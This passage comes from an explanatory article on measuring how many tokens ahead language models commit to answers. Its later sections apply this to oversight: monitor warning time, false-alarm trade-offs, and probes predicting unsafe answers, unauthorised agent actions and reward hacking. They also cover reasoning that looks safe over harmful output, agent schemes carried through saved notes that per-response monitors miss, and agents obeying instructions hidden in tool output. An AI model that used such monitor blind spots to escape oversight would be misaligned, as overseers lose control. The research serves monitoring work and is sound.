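The totals differ by at least 30 on easy problems and by 1 to 5 on hard ones. The opening is always the same, as in the arithmetic experiments by Ferreira and Swets. *Scope of Message Planning* reports a recent speech result of this kind, in which either more content or more complex content at the end of a sentence delayed its start by about 150 milliseconds.

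The fixed opening has an advantage specific to models. Its words are the same for every problem, so they give no clue to the answer, and a text-only baseline should be equally accurate at every distance. If the probe becomes more accurate over the course of the opening, the wording can't be the reason. But this design can't test for backward planning, because the words before the answer never change.

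The team uses 600 problems to train the probes, 100 to choose a layer and 300 for the final test. Half of the test problems are easy and half are hard. The probe has to predict the letter that the model writes under greedy decoding, whether or not that letter is correct.

### Comparing the probe with the text and patching the states

The text-only baseline is a small language model fine-tuned on the same 600 problems. The table gives invented results, as percentages, for the 150 hard test problems. The patching results come from the experiment described below.

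| Tokens before the answer | Probe correct | Baseline correct | Answer changed by patch | Answer changed by sham patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 60 | 58 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 72 | 58 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 80 | 58 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 88 | 58 | 32 | 6 |
| 2 | 94 | 58 | 66 | 6 |

Ten tokens before the answer, only the probe is right on 42 problems and only the baseline is right on 21. The probe's advantage is therefore 21 out of 150, or 14 percentage points. To get an interval, the team scores each problem as 1 if only the probe is right, −1 if only the baseline is right and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.63, so the 95% interval is

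0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.63 / √150,

which is about 4 to 24 points. At 13 tokens, the advantage is only 2 points and the interval includes zero.

Testing many distances and reporting the furthest success would favour lucky results. The team therefore starts at two tokens, moves outwards and stops at the first distance where the interval includes zero. This gives a readable horizon of ten tokens.

On the easy problems, the probe is right 94% of the time even at 13 tokens, but the baseline is right 92% of the time. Without the baseline, the model would seem to commit further ahead on the easy problems than on the hard ones. The result on the hard problems also depends on the choice of baseline, since a text-only predictor that had learned to add could match the probe.

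*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a further check, which is to repeat the analysis on a model with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found apparent responses because it didn't correct for the large number of tests. Similarly, the paper shows that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights.

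The team can retrain the probe on shuffled labels, which should bring its accuracy down to chance. If the real score beats the scores from all 20 shuffles, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, the smallest that 20 shuffles can give. The team should also probe a copy of the model with random weights, because its hidden states may still carry enough information about the numbers for the probe to predict the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the hidden states, but that is a poor control for an ordinary linear probe, because training can usually adjust the probe's weights to undo the rotation.

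For the causal test, the team pairs each hard problem with another that has the opposite answer. They take the hidden states at one position in the model's run on the second problem, at every layer, and copy them into the same position in its run on the first. Then they let the model finish its reply. The sham patch instead uses a second problem with the same answer as the first, so it disturbs the model in a similar way but shouldn't favour the other letter.

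They don't test the last word of the opening, "is", because the final-layer hidden state there directly determines the probabilities for the letter. Copying that state would change the answer whether or not the model had looked ahead.

Four tokens before the answer, the real patch changes the answer 26 percentage points more often than the sham, with an interval of about 18 to 34. At seven tokens, the difference is 2 points and the interval includes zero. The causal horizon for a single position is therefore four tokens. The information readable at seven tokens may still matter, because the model could recover it from other positions. Patching every position from the start of the reply up to that point would be a stronger test.

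### Sampling replies and computing the lead

The team then samples 40 replies to each hard problem. On 111 of the 150 problems, at least 36 replies give the same letter. It would be natural to repeat the sampling from each word of the opening, to see when the answer becomes settled, but in this study that can't work. If the model always writes the required opening,

p(A | prompt) = p(A | prompt and opening).

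The split between A and B is then the same at every position, apart from sampling error. A researcher who counted an answer as settled when 90% of samples agreed would report a horizon of 13 tokens for all 111 problems, even if the model compared the totals only at the last word.

To find the commitment point, the team has to interrupt the sentence. At each position, they compare the probability of a new line reading "Answer: A" with that of "Answer: B", and use the same margin of 2 as Zhang and colleagues. Comparing the sentence's two natural endings would fail, as sampling would, because both endings contain the rest of the opening.

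The team runs each problem twice, with the two labels swapped the second time, and records the shorter of the two leads. This prevents an early preference that matches the final answer by luck from inflating the lead. A preference for one letter can match the final answer in one version, but it has to change in the other. If the preference never reaches the required margin before the answer, the team records a lead of zero.

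In this invented example, the mean lead is 5.1 tokens on hard problems, with a standard deviation of 4.0, and 9.8 tokens on easy problems. The 95% interval for the hard-problem mean is 5.1 ± 1.96 × 4.0 / √150, or 4.5 to 5.7 tokens.

This formula uses the number of problems, 150, rather than the 1,950 measurements the team made at 13 positions in each reply, because neighbouring positions in a reply are closely related. Treating all the measurements as independent would make the interval about 3.6 times too narrow. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole replies, which gives an interval of 14.9 to 20.2 tokens for the mean lead on their main task.

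The opening words can't explain the difference of 4.7 tokens between easy and hard problems, but the model may not be working out easy comparisons sooner. Its preference might become stable at the same point on both kinds of problem and pass the threshold earlier on easy ones because it is stronger. The team should repeat the calculation with no minimum margin and with several other thresholds. If the difference disappears without a margin, it came from the strength of the preference rather than its timing.

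The researchers should also vary the length of the opening, because every extra word gives the model another round of computation before the answer. Suppose they shorten it to "The larger one is" and the mean lead on hard problems falls to 3.2 tokens, with no loss of accuracy. The original lead of 5.1 tokens would then depend partly on the length of the opening, much as speakers' preparation depends on how much time their first words give them.

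### Three horizons and the sentence to publish

The team measured three horizons on the hard problems. Up to ten tokens ahead, the answer can be predicted better from the hidden states than from the text. Patching a single position changes the answer up to four tokens ahead, and the model's preference becomes stable 5.1 tokens ahead on average. If the team had compared the probe with random guessing instead of the text, they could have reported 13 tokens for the first horizon, because the probe's accuracy at that distance, 60% on 150 problems, is significantly better than 50%.

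These three figures measure different things, and none is the model's true planning horizon. The first is needed to predict answers from hidden states, and the second to change answers by editing a single position. The third shows how long the model kept generating text after its preference stopped changing.

Some reporting rules follow from the places where the study could have gone wrong:

- Name the exact model, the content and the decoding method, and explain how the output divides into tokens.
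- State where in the conversation the test took place and how long the opening was.
- Report every distance and layer tested, including the failures.
- Give the baseline's score beside the probe's, and the sham patch's effect beside the real one's.
- Calculate intervals over problems, and say how many replies never reached the threshold.
- Repeat the test with different wording. When Zhang and colleagues trained linear readouts of the preference on one prompt format, their predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the true values in that format. Readouts trained on other formats managed only about 0.4 on a reworded prompt.

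*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. The team could publish this sentence, with the model's name filled in:

"In 150 hard comparisons with a fixed 12-token opening and greedy decoding, the model's hidden states predicted its answer better than a fine-tuned text baseline did, up to 10 tokens before the answer (advantage 14 percentage points, 95% interval 4 to 24). Patching one position changed the answer more often than a sham patch did, up to 4 tokens before the answer. The model's preference became stable a mean of 5.1 tokens before the answer (4.5 to 5.7)."

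Shortening the result to "the model plans ten tokens ahead" would overstate it. The ten-token figure comes only from a probe, and the fixed opening made it impossible to test whether the upcoming answer shapes the words before it.

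## What a horizon estimate offers to oversight

The results of that invented study would help someone overseeing the model. The commitment point separates text that could have shaped the answer from text that came too late to do so. The readable horizon shows how early a monitor could predict the answer, which matters most when the model is an agent and the answer is an action someone might want to stop, such as deleting a file.

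### Which part of the reasoning to read

If a model settles on a decision early, a reader can learn little about how it did so from the reasoning that follows. In mazes, gpt-oss-20b typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, so the first half is the place to look for an explanation. If a model already leans strongly towards a tool call before it starts to reason, the explanation lies mostly in the prompt and the hidden states.

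Even the text before the commitment point can omit evidence that influenced the model's output. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that removing influential evidence changed the model's forecast but not its written reasoning in 23% of high-impact cases.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied when four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters settle on refusing a request or complying with it. For each prompt, they sampled eight chains of thought, cut each one at several points, and sampled eight final responses from every cut. If q is the share of those responses that are refusals, their measure of how open the outcome remains is

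4q(1 − q).

This score is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. A fifth of the way through the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. The researchers call this near zero, which slightly overstates the agreement. One dissenting response out of eight gives a score of 0.44, so up to 45% of the shortened chains could still have led to both outcomes.

The written reasoning often seemed undecided when the outcome was nearly settled, so a reader might think the model could still either refuse or comply. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. About 74% of the switches between refusal and compliance came when at least 95% of sampled responses already had the same outcome.

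Ri and colleagues also predicted the outcome from the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. But their text-only control used only that token. A classifier given the whole prompt might do as well as the probe, since some requests are much more obviously harmful than others.

### How much warning a monitor gives

Warning time is the time between a monitor's alarm and the action it predicts:

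warning time = tokens from alarm to action / tokens written per second.

If a model writes 50 tokens a second, an alarm raised 400 tokens before the flagged content gives 8 seconds of warning. That is plenty for a program but far too little for a person who has to read the case. If the system can hold an action until someone has checked it, even a very late alarm is enough, and an earlier one mainly saves computation. Earlier alarms matter more when each word reaches a user as soon as the model writes it.

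Warning time is shorter than the lead when a monitor detects a commitment late, as the probes trained by Scalena and colleagues often did. It can be longer if the monitor raises an alarm before the model commits, but then some alarms will be for actions the model would have dropped anyway.

### Predicting unsafe answers from partial reasoning

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether a probe can predict an unsafe answer before the reasoning ends. They gave harmful requests to five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These models often comply because extra training on mathematics and science has weakened their earlier safety training. The researchers cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn, had the model answer from that point, and used an automatic judge to label the answer safe or unsafe.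 They applied a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of each sentence.

They measured success mainly with the F1 score for safe answers. If P is the share of predicted safe answers that really are safe, and R is the share of safe answers that the probe finds, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The probe scored 69 out of 100 on one set of requests, with complete chains of up to 500 tokens from the model s1.1-7B. GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 from reading the text, and a small text classifier trained for the task scored 44.

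To test early prediction, the researchers let s1.1-7B reason for up to 4,000 tokens and gave the probe only the first part, varying its length. The probe's F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. In a separate test, they trained probes to predict the answer the model would give 50 sentences later. These probes scored 50 to 60 after 30 to 40 sentences, but only 35 to 40 after five or fewer.

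In the longer runs, the probes that saw five sentences or fewer may have done worse than a rule that always predicts "safe". In the 500-token runs, a baseline that guessed "safe" at the same rate as safe answers occurred scored 27, which implies that about 27% of answers were safe. Always predicting "safe" would then score 43, and it would score about the same in the longer runs if their mix of answers was similar. An overseer also can't tell from the F1 score what share of unsafe answers the probes caught or how often they raised false alarms. Because every request was harmful, the experiment can't measure how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary users.

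In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and found that in 3 to 12% of samples, the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. Their probes, which combined hidden states from the prompt and the whole chain of thought, caught roughly 40% of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A monitor that reads only the text would presumably miss most of them, so the probes are useful even though they miss more than half.

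### Unauthorised actions and the cost of false alarms

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested whether a probe can predict an agent's actions. They built pairs of simulated tasks that differ in one fact, such as whether the owner has approved a data export. The same action is authorised in one version and not in the other, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the type of action. The agents were four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters.

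Right after an agent had read the deciding fact, a linear probe predicted a later unauthorised action with an AUROC of only 0.58, slightly better than monitors that read the text. Once the agent had finished reasoning and was about to write the tool call, the probe's AUROC was 0.94. By then a text classifier did about as well, at 0.93, and a language model that read the reasoning did slightly better than the probe. So the probe was more accurate than the other monitors only at the early stage, when none of them predicted well. Its clearer advantage is speed, since it took less than a tenth of a second, while the language model took 33 seconds.

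An invented example shows what the two AUROCs mean in practice. Suppose a service handles 10,000 agent actions a day, of which 100 are unauthorised. An early monitor has an AUROC of 0.58 and a late one 0.94. If the scores for authorised and unauthorised actions follow normal curves of equal width, then

share caught = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f)),

where f is the false-alarm rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

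| | Early monitor | Late monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 8 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Unauthorised actions caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | 9 | 71 |
| False alarms at that rate | 495 | 495 |
| False alarms per action caught | 55 | 7 |
| False alarms if the threshold is lowered to catch 80 | about 7,000 | about 870 |

The early alarm is worth acting on only if preventing one unauthorised action justifies 55 needless interruptions. It might be worth it if the response is minor, such as running a slower check on the agent's next few steps, but probably not if every alarm stops the agent and calls a person.

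Repeated checks make false alarms more common than the rate for a single check suggests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of p:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. For a monitor that checks every token, the chance will usually be lower than these figures because scores at neighbouring tokens are closely related. Setting the threshold from the highest score in each safe task is still safer. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent safe tasks to keep false alarms below 5% of tasks with 95% confidence.

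A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. Gao tested probes on a Qwen2.5-7B agent that had read malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. Each case combined up to ten attempts at the same task, so the result doesn't directly apply to an agent that tries once. It is still a good reason to ask for the detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

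A stricter limit on false alarms can also delay detection. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tests monitors that look for unsafe content while a model is writing it. When the allowed false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, the median delay rose from 5 to 8.3 tokens for the paper's own method and from 7 to 17 for a dedicated safety model.

Asking a monitor to look further ahead can also make it miss more failures. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the written record of an agent's steps to predict whether the agent will fail its task. Monitors trained to predict failure further ahead gave earlier alarms, but on two of the four benchmarks they sometimes caught fewer failures.

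How much warning overseers get may also depend on the model. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned models on examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. The signal from their probes was strongest early in the reasoning for Llama 3.1-8B and late for Qwen2.5-7B. However, the probes had learned to distinguish fully reward-hacking versions of each model from normal ones, so the timing may show where the two versions differ most, not when a particular response goes wrong.

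### Legible reasoning as a fragile opportunity

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning gives overseers a valuable chance to spot a model's intention to misbehave. A model may have to write down its steps to do a hard task. It may also tend to write them down when it doesn't have to, but overseers can rely less on this tendency because it can change.

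Models need to write steps down because of the transformer's design. While a model processes one token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from a high layer can return to a low layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Any long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text, because models learn to use language from human writing.

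"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" describes the opportunity to oversee models by reading their written reasoning as fragile, because changes in training could remove it. If developers do much more training that rewards only correct final answers, the reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. If they reward reasoning that looks good, it may become a less accurate record of how the model decides. Models that reason in hidden states might not need to write their steps at all.

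A short horizon on a hard task, such as the parity task, is consistent with the model needing its written steps. A long horizon weakens the case for relying on the text, because the model could commit to a harmful action before writing anything a monitor would notice.

How far ahead a model commits to content doesn't measure how much hidden reasoning it did. A model can pick an obvious tool before its first word with very little computation, and it might finish a complicated hidden calculation only one token before the answer. Overseers therefore also need to know what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for testing its dangerous capabilities in that condition. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring the written reasoning's legibility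 (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer).

Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. Developers could also include a horizon estimate there, if they name the content and the test. The forecasts described above, which predict unsafe answers and actions from hidden states, come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so a developer would have to repeat the measurements on its own frontier model before relying on any of these distances.

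### Whether a short horizon rules out long schemes

Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models seldom plan far ahead when they write couplets. A model that doesn't prepare a line of verse internally may still be able to pursue a scheme that takes days.

An agent can follow a long plan even if its internal horizon extends only a few words ahead, because it can write the plan down and reread it before each action instead of keeping it in a hidden state. A short horizon estimate therefore doesn't rule out long-term planning.

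Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how long a written plan affects an agent's hidden states. They had Llama-3.1-70B write a plan for a household task in a text-based game. Then they replayed the same actions and observations without the request for a plan or the model's reply, and compared the hidden states before each action:

contrast = 1 − cos(h with plan, h without plan).

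The average contrast was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second. This decrease doesn't show that the agent had dropped the plan, because the replay included the agent's later messages, which could restate parts of it. Both versions may therefore have contained some of the plan by the second action. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time instead.

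A model could also work out the plan again at each step. A driver who follows signs to the coast at every junction can get there without memorising a route. Similarly, a model with a steady preference could keep choosing actions that serve the same scheme, even if a probe at the first step detects no information about the tenth.

The probe may also have missed a plan, for instance because it was applied to the wrong layer. A short horizon for rhymes is weak evidence about how far ahead the same model prepares an action it has strong reasons to take.

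Good evidence that a model plans only a short way ahead can help an overseer decide where to look. If the model can't carry a plan internally from one step to the next, a long scheme has to depend on something the model can reread, such as its written reasoning, saved notes or files, or on a preference that recurs in its choices. A monitor that judges each response separately could miss such a scheme, so it should also examine whole tasks and whatever the model saves between them.
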